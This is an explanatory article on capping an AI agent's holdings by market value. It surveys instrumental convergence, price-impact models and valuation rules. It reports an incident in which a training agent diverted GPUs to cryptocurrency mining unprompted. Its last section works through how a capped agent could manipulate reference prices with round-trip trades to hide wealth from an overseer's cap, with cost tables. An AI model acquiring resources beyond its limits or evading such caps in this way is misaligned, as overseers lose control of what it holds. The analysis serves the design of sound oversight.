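# Capping an agent's resources by market value when the agent can move the prices

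## What a cap on the total market value of an agent's resources is

A value cap limits the total market value of everything an agent holds. The agent may be a person, a company or an AI system that acts on its own account. The limit is a single sum of money, within which the agent may hold any mix of computing power, cash, energy, land and other goods. Prices make these goods comparable, but they are also the rule's weak point, because an agent that trades on a large scale can move prices with its own orders, and some of its holdings may have no price.

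### Reasons for a limit

Interest in limiting what AI systems own goes back to Omohundro (2008), who argued in *The basic AI drives* that AI systems of almost any design would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. His later *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) gives the example of a robot built only to play chess. Computing power would help it run its algorithms and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks even though its goal is harmless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in 2012 as "instrumental convergence", which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes roughly as the idea that certain goals are useful for a very wide range of further goals.

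Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model this in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their agent acts in a universe made of separate regions, and the resources it allots to a region determine what it can do there. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action that yields some new resource without permanently using up any others. Solar panels are an example, because they return the energy spent on making them. Suppose a cheap lunch exists in a region whose state the agent does not care about, and needs only resources that the agent's other plans leave idle. Then taking it never lowers the agent's utility, and the new resources have positive value whenever the best plan requires them. The proof assumes that extra resources never hurt the agent, which is false above the limit set by a cap with a penalty.

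Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the usefulness of resources does not show that agents will pursue them, let alone to a catastrophic degree. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank for it because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He finds that neither the leading informal argument nor the best-known theorems establish that agents will pursue resources to a catastrophic degree. Even if most agents have other values that restrain them, a cap can still be justified as a limit on the exceptions, though it will seldom bind.

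A limit also helps when an agent merely makes mistakes. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) models a buyer who delegates a purchase to an error-prone AI agent. In the case it plots, the buyer's expected payoff falls to zero once the error reaches 0.4 without a budget cap, but stays positive up to 0.6 with one. There is also a legal argument based on control. *How to Count AIs* (2026) compares compute for an AI agent to food for a human, except that more compute always lets the agent do more. It infers that whoever controls an agent's resources has leverage over its choices.

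### Why a limit on one resource fails

The simplest limit names one resource and a quantity. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on AI risk, suggests that the law might let an individual own about eight unmonitored H100 chips, a type of processor used for AI. Nine would cost at least $270,000. Such a limit may work for its purpose of stopping people from building dangerous systems. But it is a weak limit on how much an agent can amass, because an agent can turn one resource into another by trade or production (convertibility). An agent at its chip limit can keep every further gain as money, then use the money to rent computing, hire people, or buy more chips when enforcement lapses.

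Conversion between money and compute already runs in both directions. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a level of autonomy at which an agent holds its own funds and spends them on model calls, storage and server rental. *Let It Flow* (2025), from an Alibaba-affiliated team, reports an incident in the opposite direction. While the team was training an agent called ROME, a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the team traced it to episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had diverted some of the graphics processors to cryptocurrency mining, though it had not been prompted to. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) noted that cryptocurrency offers agents a way into the economy. One incident during training is little evidence of how often agents will do this, but it shows that an agent can start turning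 compute into money without human involvement.

A separate limit on every resource closes the gap, but it either allows a large total or restricts each resource too tightly. With three resources and a $6,000 limit on each, the agent can hold $18,000 in all. Lowering the total to $6,000 means allowing only $2,000 of each, and an agent that legitimately needs $5,000 of computing then cannot do its work. A joint cap, which is one limit on a weighted total of many resources, avoids both problems.

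### Definition

Write the agent's holdings as a list of quantities x = (x₁, …, xₙ), one for each resource, and the prices as p = (p₁, …, pₙ), all stated in one money or good, the numéraire. A value cap is the joint cap whose weights are prices:

p·x = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ ≤ B

B is the budget. A resource's reference price is the price the rule uses for it, and the agent's slack is B minus the measured total.

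The list x needs some care even before it is priced. It should not subtract debts, because an agent could then borrow a million dollars, buy a million dollars' worth of chips and show no change. It should also add up everything under common control. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes a company that will tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a day and has fifty purchasing agents, each free to place supplier orders of up to $50,000. Checks on individual orders let the fleet overshoot the daily limit 2.4 times over, while a shared ledger kept it within the limit. The list must also be truthful. Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, says of another scheme for regulating agents that compliance costs fall only on the compliant. Similarly, a value cap does not limit assets that an agent keeps off the ledger.

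### The argument from fixed prices

Suppose that an hour on a graphics processor (a GPU-hour) costs $2, a megawatt-hour of electricity costs $50, and neither price moves. An agent under a $6,000 cap could hold any of these:

| | GPU-hours | Megawatt-hours | Dollars | p·x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening position | 1,000 | 20 | 3,000 | $6,000 |
| After trading 400 GPU-hours for 16 megawatt-hours | 600 | 36 | 3,000 | $6,000 |
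| Everything in computing | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | $6,000 |

In a fair trade, the goods given up are worth as much as the goods received. If Δx is the change in holdings, then p·Δx = 0, and so p·(x + Δx) = p·x. No sequence of such trades changes the total value of the holdings, apart from fees, which reduce it. The cap therefore also limits the agent to B/pᵢ of any one resource, which here is 3,000 GPU-hours or 120 megawatt-hours.

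Prices and their multiples are the only weights with this property, which is the argument for using market value. Suppose the rule counted a GPU-hour at $1 while the market still charged $2. The agent could spend its $3,000 in cash on 1,500 GPU-hours, which the rule would count as $1,500. It would gain $1,500 of room under the cap without becoming any richer. The agent can do this whenever the ratio of weight to price differs between two goods it can exchange, by selling the good with the higher ratio and buying the one with the lower.

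The argument concerns trade at given prices. Production can raise p·x when an agent turns inputs into something more valuable, and the cap then rightly counts the gain. Price changes are harder to deal with, even when the agent doesn't cause them. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) tracked rental prices for graphics processors on the marketplace vast.ai after new mining software came out in May 2026. The median price of an RTX 3090 rose from $0.145 to $0.276 an hour in two weeks. A $3,000 cap allows about 20,700 hours of computing at the first price and about 10,900 at the second. An agent that had filled its cap with prepaid hours at the first price would have ended up with about $5,700 worth, exceeding the cap without having done anything. *ClawCoin* (2026), which proposes a currency tied to the cost of computing, also starts from the observation that the same amount of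 money funds different amounts of work at different times. A value cap limits purchasing power, but the physical quantities it allows can change. The agent's own orders may also move prices, an effect called price impact.

### Four conditions on the measurement

Let a stand for the full record of what the agent has done, and s for circumstances beyond its influence, such as the weather or other people's tastes. Let M(x, a, s) be the measured value that the rule assigns to holdings x. A cap that does its job would meet four conditions:

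- Agent-independence: M(x, a, s) = M(x, a′, s) for all holdings x, all circumstances s and any two records a and a′. No action of the agent changes the measurement except by changing the quantities it holds. Under a value cap M equals p(a, s)·x, so the reference prices themselves must not depend on a. Other traders' reactions to the agent do not belong in s, because they are among the effects of what it did.
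- Monotonicity: if x′ contains at least as much of every resource as x, then M(x′, a, s) ≥ M(x, a, s). A rule that valued 5 units at $5 each and 8 units at $2 each would violate this, since the larger pile would count as $16 and the smaller as $25. Negative prices violate it too, because the agent could then lower its total by taking on more.
- Completeness: every resource has a price. If the rule counts an unpriced resource as zero, that resource becomes the natural place to store wealth.
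- Computability in advance: the rule can work out the measured value of a proposed set of holdings before the agent acts, in time to block the action.

If everything has a fixed positive price, the four conditions hold trivially. In real markets, each of them is in doubt. On completeness, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) maintains that no defensible exchange rate converts an exposed customer record into dollars, and that fixing one only hides a value judgement inside a constant. The paper is about the harm agents do, which is harder to price than what they own, but pricing a stolen password or a large following poses much the same problem.

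The last condition can cause problems because prices can change between the check and the act. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) built a guard for AI agents that control cryptocurrency wallets and tested it on scripted attacks. In 50 of the scenarios, the attacker changed conditions after the check and before the transaction went through. A version that only simulated the transaction beforehand missed all 50. The full guard made the transaction cancel itself if the outcome fell outside bounds proved in advance, and the attacker gained nothing in any of the 50.

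### Holdings and spending

In *ClawCoin*'s bookkeeping identity, an agent's treasury next period equals its current treasury plus revenue minus operating cost: T′ = T + R − K. A cap on holdings limits the stock T, while a cap on spending limits the flow K.

A spending cap does not limit how much an agent accumulates. An agent that earns $500 a day and can spend at most $100 a day adds at least $400 a day to its treasury, or $146,000 in a year. A holdings cap limits accumulation but not total spending. An agent that can hold at most $6,000 can still earn and spend $6,000 every day, or $2.19 million in a year. A spending cap therefore suits a principal who worries about losses, while a holdings cap suits one who worries about accumulation.

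Existing proposals for AI agents mostly limit flows or exposures. Non-exhaustive searches of preprints and AI alignment forums up to December 2026 found no worked-out proposal to cap the total market value of an agent's holdings. Ghosh's proposal is the closest. It limits the dollar value a wallet may lose in one session, lets prices vary within a band, and refuses to move tokens that have no price. *Bounded Agents* (2026) caps many resources jointly, but weights each by a score between 0 and 1 for the damage that access to it could do. The infrastructure assigns these scores at deployment. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) caps the penalties an agent could owe under its active contracts, and raises the cap as the agent's certified robustness increases. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider special currencies that agents might exchange,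 under human oversight, for a compute budget or a budget for acting in the real world.

The researcher Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout on the alignment forums, proposed a way to discourage an agent from accumulating resources without pricing them. His impact measure penalizes actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals. He thought it made major progress against the drive to acquire resources, but has since added a note to the post saying that its treatment of reward as a specification of goals was a misconception.

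### Which way misstatement pays

When the cap B is fixed, the agent gains from a low valuation, because each dollar by which the rule undervalues its holdings leaves it another dollar of room under the cap.

A cap that depends on the agent's own measured wealth can reverse this. If the cap is a percentage of current wealth, it has to apply to only part of the holdings, since total wealth cannot be limited to 25% of itself. Suppose computing may make up at most 25% of the wealth of the agent in the table. The agent starts with $2,000 of computing out of $6,000, which exceeds the $1,500 limit. If it can get its 20 megawatt-hours valued at $150 each instead of $50, its measured wealth rises to $8,000 and the limit rises to $2,000, so it meets the cap without any change in what it owns. This agent wants a low value for computing and a high value for everything else. Under a cap that lets wealth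 grow by at most 10% a quarter, the agent wants a high figure for the last quarter and a low one for this quarter.

Spending limits differ in a similar way. Under a plain limit on outlays, the agent gains by understating the price of what it gives up. Ghosh's limit counts losses, the value of what leaves the wallet minus the value of what arrives, so the agent also gains by overstating the value of what it receives.

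A rule that set a minimum on an agent's resources, instead of a maximum, would always reward the agent for overstating their value. *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes that AI systems should be able to hold property and make contracts, and Pearson argues in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that money disciplines only those with something to lose. If the law required agents to keep a minimum amount of capital at stake, they would have the same motive as a thinly capitalised bank to make their assets look valuable.

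Most finance research on misvaluation concerns holders like that bank, or fund managers whose pay rises with the reported value of the fund. The safeguards designed for them can have the opposite effect on an agent under a fixed cap. For example, valuing inventory at the lower of cost and market price protects investors from inflated figures. But the same rule would let a capped agent that bought chips cheaply count them at the purchase price for as long as it kept them, even if their market price rose.

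## How the agent's own buying, selling and producing change the measured value

The argument from fixed prices holds for a price taker, a trader too small to change prices noticeably. A large agent's purchases tend to raise the price of what it already holds, while its sales and production tend to lower it. Fair trades therefore change the measured value p·x, even if the agent doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

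### Why orders move prices

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, built the standard model of price impact. An insider knows what an asset will turn out to be worth, noise traders buy and sell at random, and market makers set the price and take the other side of the trades. The market makers see only the sum of everyone's orders. Heavy buying might come from an insider with good news, so they set the price equal to the value they expect given that sum. In equilibrium the price is a straight-line function of the net order y:

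p = p₀ + λy

Here p₀ is the price before trading. The slope λ is half the standard deviation of the asset's value divided by the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders, so an order of a given size moves the price less when there is more noise trading. Kyle defines the depth of the market as 1/λ, the order size that moves the price by one dollar.

Suppose the asset costs $100, its value has a standard deviation of $10, and the noise orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 units. Then λ is $0.005 per unit. An agent that holds 10,000 units and buys 1,000 more raises the price by $5 on average, to $105. It pays $105,000 for units valued at $105,000, so the new units don't change its measured total, but the price rise adds $50,000 to the measured value of the units it already held. If the agent had sold 1,000 units instead, its measured total would have fallen by $50,000. In general,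 when the agent trades at the new prices p′, its measured total changes by (p′ − p)·x, where p is the old prices and x is its holdings before the trade.

Since the market makers in this model cannot tell who sent an order, an agent that buys chips because it needs them moves the price as much as one that buys on secret information.

### The square-root law

In real markets, impact grows more slowly than the size of the order. Large traders usually split an order into many small ones, and researchers call the whole a metaorder. The average change in price over a metaorder of size Q follows what they call the square-root law:

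I ≈ Yσ√(Q/V)

I is the proportional change in price, V the market's daily trading volume, σ the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price change), and Y a constant of roughly 1. With σ at 2%, a volume of 1 million units a day and Y = 1, an order for 100,000 units moves the price by about 0.63%. An order a tenth that size still moves it by 0.2%.

Small orders can therefore matter a lot to a large holder. Suppose an agent has 5 million of these units at $100 each and spends $1 million on another 10,000. The 0.2% rise adds about $1 million to the measured value of its existing holdings. That rise is only an average, and a typical day's price change would move the value of the same holdings by $10 million. Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer (2012), in *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation*, note that the impact of an ordinary order is almost invisible to the naked eye. An overseer could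 estimate how much of a change in measured value the agent had caused, but could not determine it from the price alone.

The best evidence for the square-root law comes from Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, which covers every trading account in all liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They treated successive market orders by one trader in the same direction as a metaorder, and estimated the exponent δ in I ∝ Q^δ, where I is the price impact and Q is the size of the metaorder. The average across 2,299 sets of stock data was 0.489. The same method also gave 0.489 on simulated prices that followed an exact square root, so correcting for this bias gives 0.500. When they estimated the exponent separately for each of 1,293 active traders, the average was 0.493.

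In *What the Tokyo data cornucopia reveals about market impact*, Jean-Philippe Bouchaud of the investment firm Capital Fund Management concludes that the flow of orders moves prices mechanically, whether or not the traders know anything. If he is right, an agent's trades move the price even when its reasons for trading are innocent.

The size of the effect is less certain than its shape. Sato and Kanazawa's average estimate of the coefficient Y across stocks was 0.842. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) found 0.69 for Apple shares between December 2024 and August 2025, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. The data clearly favoured a square root over a straight line, but Vasaikar had to reconstruct the metaorders from anonymous records. A cap that corrected prices for the agent's impact could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

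Trading more slowly reduces an agent's effect on the price less than one might expect. According to Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, an order executed at 0.1% of market volume has essentially the same impact as an equally large one executed at 1%. The reason is disputed. Bonart's *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) derives the square-root law from the fact that price changes are close to unpredictable, with or without any one trader. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth object that the market would then have to identify which anonymous trades came from the same trader, which they find implausible.

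Bouchaud and colleagues say that researchers typically observe the square-root law for orders up to about a tenth of a day's volume. Caccioli and his co-authors expect much larger impact when a trader takes so much of the volume that other traders cannot replenish the supply of offers. The evidence covers shares, futures, currencies and crypto assets, so applying the law to computing or electricity is an extrapolation. The law also describes single metaorders, whereas the relation between prices and the combined order imbalance of all traders is closer to a straight line. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) tries to reconcile the two. It may therefore be wrong to treat the purchases of many independent agents as one big order.

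### How long the effect lasts

The agent keeps what it buys, so a cap has to value the holdings long after the trade. *Learning to Strategically Acquire Resources in Competition* (Hossain, Shi and colleagues, 2026) models agents that compete for a resource such as computing time. In each round, the net demand D permanently raises the underlying price by αD, and buyers in that round pay an additional βD. Suppose a GPU-hour starts at $2.00, α is $0.001, β is $0.002, and one agent buys 100 hours while nobody else trades. It pays $2.30 an hour. If nobody trades in the next round, the price is $2.10, and the measured value of the agent's 100 hours falls from $230 to $210 without any further action by the agent.

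In financial markets, the price impact of a trade seems to fade only partly, over days or weeks. Bouchaud's column *Markets never forget* cites an estimate by the economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen that $1 of buying in the US stock market adds about $5 to its total value over several months. On that estimate, an agent that owned 1% of the market would gain about five cents on its existing holdings for every dollar it spent. The column also reports that money flowing into exchange-traded funds pushes up the prices of the assets they hold, especially illiquid ones. This makes the funds appear to perform well, even without any fraud.

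### A purchase through a constant-product pool

Some markets set their prices by formula, so the effect of a purchase on the price can be calculated exactly. A constant-product pool is a program that holds stocks of two assets and trades with anyone, so long as the product of the two quantities stays the same (apart from fees). Angeris, Kao and colleagues show in *An analysis of Uniswap markets* (2019) that the price for a very small trade is the ratio of the two stocks. Uniswap, a leading exchange of this type, averaged $4.5 billion of trades a day as of September 2025 (Baude, Challet and Muni Toke, *Optimal execution on Uniswap v2/v3 under transient price impact*, 2026).

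Suppose a pool holds 1,000 units of a resource and $1,000,000, so the price is $1,000 per unit. Before fees, trades must keep the product of the two amounts at 1 billion. If an agent buys 500 units, the pool has 500 left and must hold $2,000,000, so the agent pays $1,000,000, or $2,000 per unit on average. The new price is $2,000,000 / 500 = $4,000. The agent's 500 units now have a marked value (quantity times current price) of $2,000,000, but selling them all back to the pool would return $1,000,000 before fees.

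Other purchases from the same starting point work out as follows:

| Units bought | Cost | Price afterwards | Marked value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10,101 | $1,020 | $10,203 |
| 100 | $111,111 | $1,235 | $123,457 |
| 500 | $1,000,000 | $4,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 900 | $9,000,000 | $100,000 | $90,000,000 |

The marked value always exceeds the cost, because the rule values every unit at the price of the last one. For a purchase of 10 units the difference is only $102, but an agent whose cash already fills its cap would breach the cap by buying anything. The price also climbs quickly, because it rises with the square of the pool's cash. *Option Pricing on Automated Market Maker Tokens* (2026) gives an example in which a deposit worth 10% of the reserve raises the price by 21%, since 1.1² = 1.21.

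The $4,000 price will last only if the pool is the main market for the resource. Angeris and colleagues show that otherwise the pool's price must stay close to the outside price. If units still cost $1,000 elsewhere, other traders will buy them there and sell them into the pool until its price is back at about $1,000. The measured value of the agent's 500 units soon falls from $2,000,000 to about $500,000, although the agent has held the same units throughout.

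This also violates agent-independence. Just after the purchase, the rule values the agent's 500 units at $2,000,000. If the agent had brought in the same 500 units from elsewhere and left the pool alone, the rule would have valued them at $500,000.

### Three valuations of a large holding

There are two obvious alternatives to marked value. Liquidation value is the cash a holder would receive by selling the whole position, counting the fall in price that the sale causes. Replacement cost is the cash needed to buy the whole position, counting the rise. For a small holding the three nearly agree. For an agent that obtained its units elsewhere, and a pool that still has 1,000 units and $1,000,000, they come out like this:

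| Units held | Liquidation value | Marked value | Replacement cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9,901 | $10,000 | $10,101 |
| 100 | $90,909 | $100,000 | $111,111 |
| 500 | $333,333 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 900 | $473,684 | $900,000 | $9,000,000 |
| 10,000 | $909,091 | $10,000,000 | No sum is enough |

Caccioli and colleagues propose that investors and regulators use liquidation value. Market prices, they point out, are only marginal prices, which apply to the sale of a very small quantity. Under the square-root law, an investor who sells Q shares one after another receives on average a price that is lower by two-thirds of the final impact, because the price has fallen less for the earlier shares. The position is then worth:

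p₀Q(1 − ⅔Yσ√(Q/V))

Their example is a holding of 5% of a company whose shares have a daily volume of 0.5% of the company's value and a daily volatility of 2%. They report that selling it would lower the price by about 6%, which corresponds to Y = 1. With their stated Y = 0.5, the drop would be about 3%. If the price falls by 6%, the discount on the whole holding is about 4%. The holding is ten times the daily volume, which is well beyond the range in which researchers usually observe the law.

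The proposal is mainly about debt. Take an investor with $100 million of assets and $89 million of loans. If selling everything would push the price down by 17%, the average sale price would be 11% below the current one, and the proceeds would only just repay the lenders. With any greater impact, selling would leave the investor bankrupt. The assets' value at current prices does not reflect this risk. While the investor was buying, the purchases raised the price and made the position look more profitable than it was. *How Price Impact Distorts Accounting P&L* (Webster, 2022) proves a similar result in a standard model of temporary impact, where an investor's price impact mechanically inflates the profit reported at market prices. This extra profit shrinks slowly if the investor waits and disappears if the investor sells.

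For a capped agent, the same inflation has the opposite effect, because it uses up room under the cap just after a purchase. The room returns as the purchase's effect on the price fades, so the agent might breach the cap on Monday and comply on Friday with the same holdings. If the overseer made it sell on Monday, the sale would lower the price again, and the agent would end up holding less than the cap was meant to allow.

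Liquidation value removes this problem, but it is far too lax. A lender wants to know how much cash a sale would raise, so it prudently counts a large position at less than its market price. The person setting a cap is worried about what the agent could do with the resources if it kept them. Liquidation value discounts the largest positions most, and those are the ones the cap is meant to prevent. In the pool example, a seller can never get more than the $1,000,000 in the pool, so a cap of $1,000,000 on liquidation value would let the agent hold any number of units.

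The discount is modest for widely traded shares and severe in thin markets, where it is easiest for one agent to own most of the supply. It also grows in a crisis, when volatility rises and trading volume falls. Caccioli and his co-authors fear that the larger discount would lead investors to sell in a panic, so they suggest averaging volatility and volume over about six months. Under a cap, a larger discount would let the agent accumulate more just when other holders were desperate to sell.

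Replacement cost errs in the safer direction, since it counts the largest positions at more than their market price. A cap of $1,000,000 on replacement cost allows 500 units in the example, half of what the pool holds. But the rule has to specify which state of the market to use. After the agent has bought 500 units from the pool, only 500 remain, and no sum of money would buy 500 more. The valuer would have to price the agent's units as if they were back on the market. An agent could also lower its measured total by splitting a position. Two accounts with 250 units each would count for $333,333 apiece, or $666,667 together, unless the rule combined them first.

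Accounting rules use marked value. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 13 Fair Value Measurement* requires companies to value a position in an actively traded asset at the quoted price multiplied by the quantity, even if normal daily trading could not absorb the position and an order to sell it might move the price (paragraph 80). Paragraph 69 forbids a "blockage factor", a discount for the size of the holding, but allows a premium for a controlling interest in a company because control counts as a feature of the asset.

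An investor may find this rule too generous to the company, but it is a better starting point for a cap than liquidation value because it doesn't discount the agent's holdings for their size. However, it doesn't correct for price increases caused by the agent's own purchases. If the pool counted as an active market, a company that had just spent $1,000,000 on 500 units would report them at $2,000,000.

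### When the agent produces

Buying makes the measured value too high, but production can make it far too low. Suppose an agent makes the whole supply of some component, and the market price per unit is 1000·(100/q)² dollars when it offers q units for sale. With 100 units, the price is $1,000 and the stock counts as $100,000. With ten times as many units, the price is $10 and the stock counts as $10,000, a tenth of the earlier value.

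Monotonicity therefore fails. The whole stock is worth 10,000,000/q dollars, so with a $50,000 cap, holding the whole stock would be a violation at 100 units but not at 200. The value falls towards zero as q grows, so an agent that makes the component abundant enough can hold any amount of it under any cap.

This extreme result depends on how buyers respond. The total value falls when a 1% increase in quantity lowers the price by more than 1%, which economists call inelastic demand. If ten times the supply only lowered the price from $1,000 to $316, the stock would count as $316,000. Monotonicity would hold, but the measured value would only slightly more than triple when the agent's stock grew tenfold.

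The undercount also requires that the new units reach the market or that buyers expect them. If the agent hid its extra 900 units in a warehouse, the price would stay at $1,000 and an honest count of the stock would come to $1,000,000. The undercount therefore favours an agent that sells openly at low prices or publishes a cheaper way of making the component, both of which people would normally welcome.

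Price reflects what someone would pay for one more unit, so it is a poor measure of what the whole stock can do. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) describes the price as the point where "a vanishing supply meets a vanishing demand". Water is cheap in most places because it is plentiful, although nobody can live without it. In the component example, buyers who each paid the most they were willing to pay would spend $90,000 on the additional 900 units, yet adding those units lowers the marked value of the whole stock by $90,000. If the components are processors, 1,000 of them can do about ten times as much computing as 100, whether they cost $1,000 or $10 each.

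### The set of permitted holdings

With fixed prices and two resources, the holdings that a cap B permits form a triangle. The triangle is bounded, so the agent can hold only a limited amount of each resource. It is also convex, so any mixture of two permitted holdings is permitted too. If prices depend on the holdings x, the permitted set is every x with p(x)·x ≤ B, which can be unbounded and non-convex.

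Buying from the pool raises the price, which only shrinks the set of holdings the cap allows. A $1,000,000 cap allows 1,000 units at the opening price of $1,000. If the rule uses the price after the purchase, it allows about 382 units, which cost the agent about $618,000.

Production can split the set of permitted holdings in two. If the component keeps the same price formula but other suppliers have 100 units, an agent with x units faces a price of 1000·(100/(100 + x))² dollars. The value of its holdings peaks at $25,000, when it has 100 units. A $20,000 cap then permits up to 38 units, forbids 39 to 261, and permits 262 or more. If an overseer checks each production run in advance, the outcome depends on the size of the batch. An agent that makes ten units at a time has to stop at 30, while an agent that makes 300 at once passes the check. Price here depends only on how much the agent holds,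 so the rule satisfies agent-independence, but it sets no upper limit on the agent's holdings.

A cap on liquidation value also pushes the agent to concentrate its holdings in a single resource, and lets it corner that market. Suppose two resources each trade in their own pool of 1,000 units and $1,000,000, and the cap on their combined liquidation value is $1,000,000. The agent may hold 4,000 units of one resource and none of the other, which counts as $800,000, but it may not hold 2,000 units of each, which counts as $1,333,333.

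These shapes also undermine results that would help predict what capped agents will do. Hossain and colleagues prove that agents competing to buy a resource have exactly one equilibrium. Their proof assumes that the set of purchases open to each agent is convex and bounded, and that this set depends only on what the agent knows when it starts. Under a value cap, the set also depends on what the other agents buy. In the GPU-hour example, a rival's purchase of 100 hours raises the lasting price from $2.00 to $2.10. An agent that had filled a $6,000 cap with 3,000 hours is then $300 over the cap.

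## Deliberate manipulation of the reference price, and defences against it

An agent that understands how a cap measures its holdings can deliberately lower their market price. The price only needs to be low when the holdings are valued, and can recover afterwards. Economists have mostly studied manipulation as a way to make money, and in many models it loses money. A capped agent may still have a reason to do it, because a lower price also lets it hold more without exceeding the cap.

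### Actions, information and trade

Allen and Gale, in *Stock Price Manipulation* (1992), distinguish three kinds of manipulation. Action-based manipulation changes what an asset is worth, or what people think it is worth. For example, a manager might sell the company's shares short (betting that the price will fall) and then close a factory. Information-based manipulation relies on false reports and rumours. Trade-based manipulation uses only buying and selling. The US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 made the first two harder by barring managers from selling their own firm's shares short and barring the release of false information about a firm.

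A capped agent could use any of these. If it owns a large stock of one type of chip, it could withdraw a program that other people need to run the chip, spread a rumour that the chip fails early, or sell a few hundred chips just before the reference price is recorded. Withdrawing the program would ruin an ordinary investor who wanted to sell the chips, but an agent that keeps a copy and wants to use the chips loses very little.

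Trade-based manipulation is hard to profit from because buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so a trader who does both tends to buy high and sell low. Allen and Gale show that a trader with no special knowledge can still profit, provided that investors think the trader might know something. Investors would easily suspect this of a capable AI agent, so its sales might lower the price more than an ordinary trader's would.

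### When a round trip makes money by itself

In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (2004), Huberman and Stanzl ask what relation between trades and prices would rule out profits of this kind. They define a round trip as a series of trades that sums to zero, so the trader ends with the same holdings as before, and a price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit. Their trader has no opinion about where the price is heading and knows only how prices respond to orders.

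A trade can have both a temporary and a lasting effect on the price. If the lasting effect depends only on the trade's size, and that relationship stays the same over time, the effect must be proportional to size. Otherwise a trader could make unlimited expected profits, with a risk that becomes negligible in comparison. The temporary effect can take a more general form.

For example, suppose the price starts at $100 and a trade of q units permanently moves it by $0.10 × √q. A trader buys 100 units one at a time. Each purchase raises the price by $0.10, so it climbs to $110 and the trader pays a total of $10,505. The trader then sells all 100 units in a single order, which lowers the price by only $1, and receives $10,900, for a profit of $395. If every unit moved the price by $0.10 regardless of order size, the single sale would lower the price by $10 and the trader would lose $505.

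The trader could also do this in reverse, selling 100 units one at a time, which pushes the price down to $90, and then buying them back in one order at $91, again for a profit of $395. A capped agent would prefer this version because the price is low between the sales and the purchase.

The effect of a metaorder on the price partly fades, and whether the square-root law of price impact allows such profits depends on how it fades. Mastromatteo, Bouchaud and co-authors (2014) derive the law from a model of the orders waiting in the market and prove that their model allows no price manipulation. Other combinations of response and fading do allow it, such as a square-root response that fades exponentially. Huberman and Stanzl also show that Kyle's model, in which the response is linear, allows no manipulation, contrary to a conjecture by the economist Fischer Black.

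### What a cap adds to the calculation

Suppose a round trip loses L dollars and gives the agent S dollars of slack when the rule reads the price. Let θ be what a dollar of slack is worth to the agent until the next reading. If it could use an extra dollar of resources to earn five cents in that time, θ is 0.05. The round trip is worthwhile whenever

θS > L

A market that satisfies Huberman and Stanzl's condition guarantees that L is not negative on average. It does not guarantee that L exceeds θS.

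Suppose an agent holds 4,000 units of a resource, and a constant-product pool holds 1,000 units and $1,000,000. The price is $1,000 per unit, so the agent's holdings are valued at $4,000,000. The agent then sells 1,000 units to the pool for $500,000, which leaves the pool with 2,000 units and $500,000 and lowers the price to $250. The agent's remaining 3,000 units are now valued at $750,000, so its measured total, including the cash, is $1,250,000.

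The agent then buys the 1,000 units back. If nobody else has traded, they cost the same $500,000, and the pool returns to its original state. With a fee of 0.3% on each trade, the agent pays about $3,000 in total to hide $2,750,000 of its wealth at the moment of measurement.

To keep more than the cap allows, the agent has to acquire other resources between selling its units and buying them back. Suppose the cap is $4,000,000 and the rule checks each acquisition at the current price. After its sale, the agent uses new income to acquire $2,750,000 of energy contracts, reaching the limit exactly. It then asks to spend its $500,000 on the 1,000 units. At $250 each, its 4,000 units would count as $1,000,000, and with the contracts the total would be $3,750,000, so the rule allows the purchase. The purchase returns the price to $1,000, and the agent now holds resources worth $6,750,000. A check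 at the price after the purchase would have blocked it.

If the rule also measures the holdings on fixed dates and makes the agent sell any excess, the agent has to repeat the manoeuvre each time. With quarterly measurement this costs about $12,000 a year, or 0.4% of the extra $2,750,000. With daily measurement it costs about $1.1 million a year, or 40%. Frequent measurement is therefore a defence, but it only multiplies the cost of each manoeuvre, which may be tiny.

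### How other traders raise the cost

The $3,000 figure assumes that nobody reacts to a 75% fall in the price. If another trader buys 100 units from the pool before the agent returns, the agent has to pay about $585,000 for its 1,000 units instead of $500,000, which raises its loss to about $88,000 including fees. If the resource still sells for $1,000 elsewhere, other traders will restore the pool's price, and the agent will then have to pay $1,000,000 on the outside market for units it sold for $500,000.

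A loss of $500,000 sounds like a strong deterrent, but the agent doesn't have to push the price so far. Here is what smaller sales would cost if other traders always restored the price and the agent bought its units back outside at $1,000, ignoring fees:

| Units sold | Price at the reading | Slack gained | Loss | Loss per dollar of slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $980 | $78,718 | $99 | 0.1 cents |
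| 100 | $826 | $685,950 | $9,091 | 1.3 cents |
| 500 | $444 | $2,111,111 | $166,667 | 7.9 cents |
| 1,000 | $250 | $2,750,000 | $500,000 | 18.2 cents |

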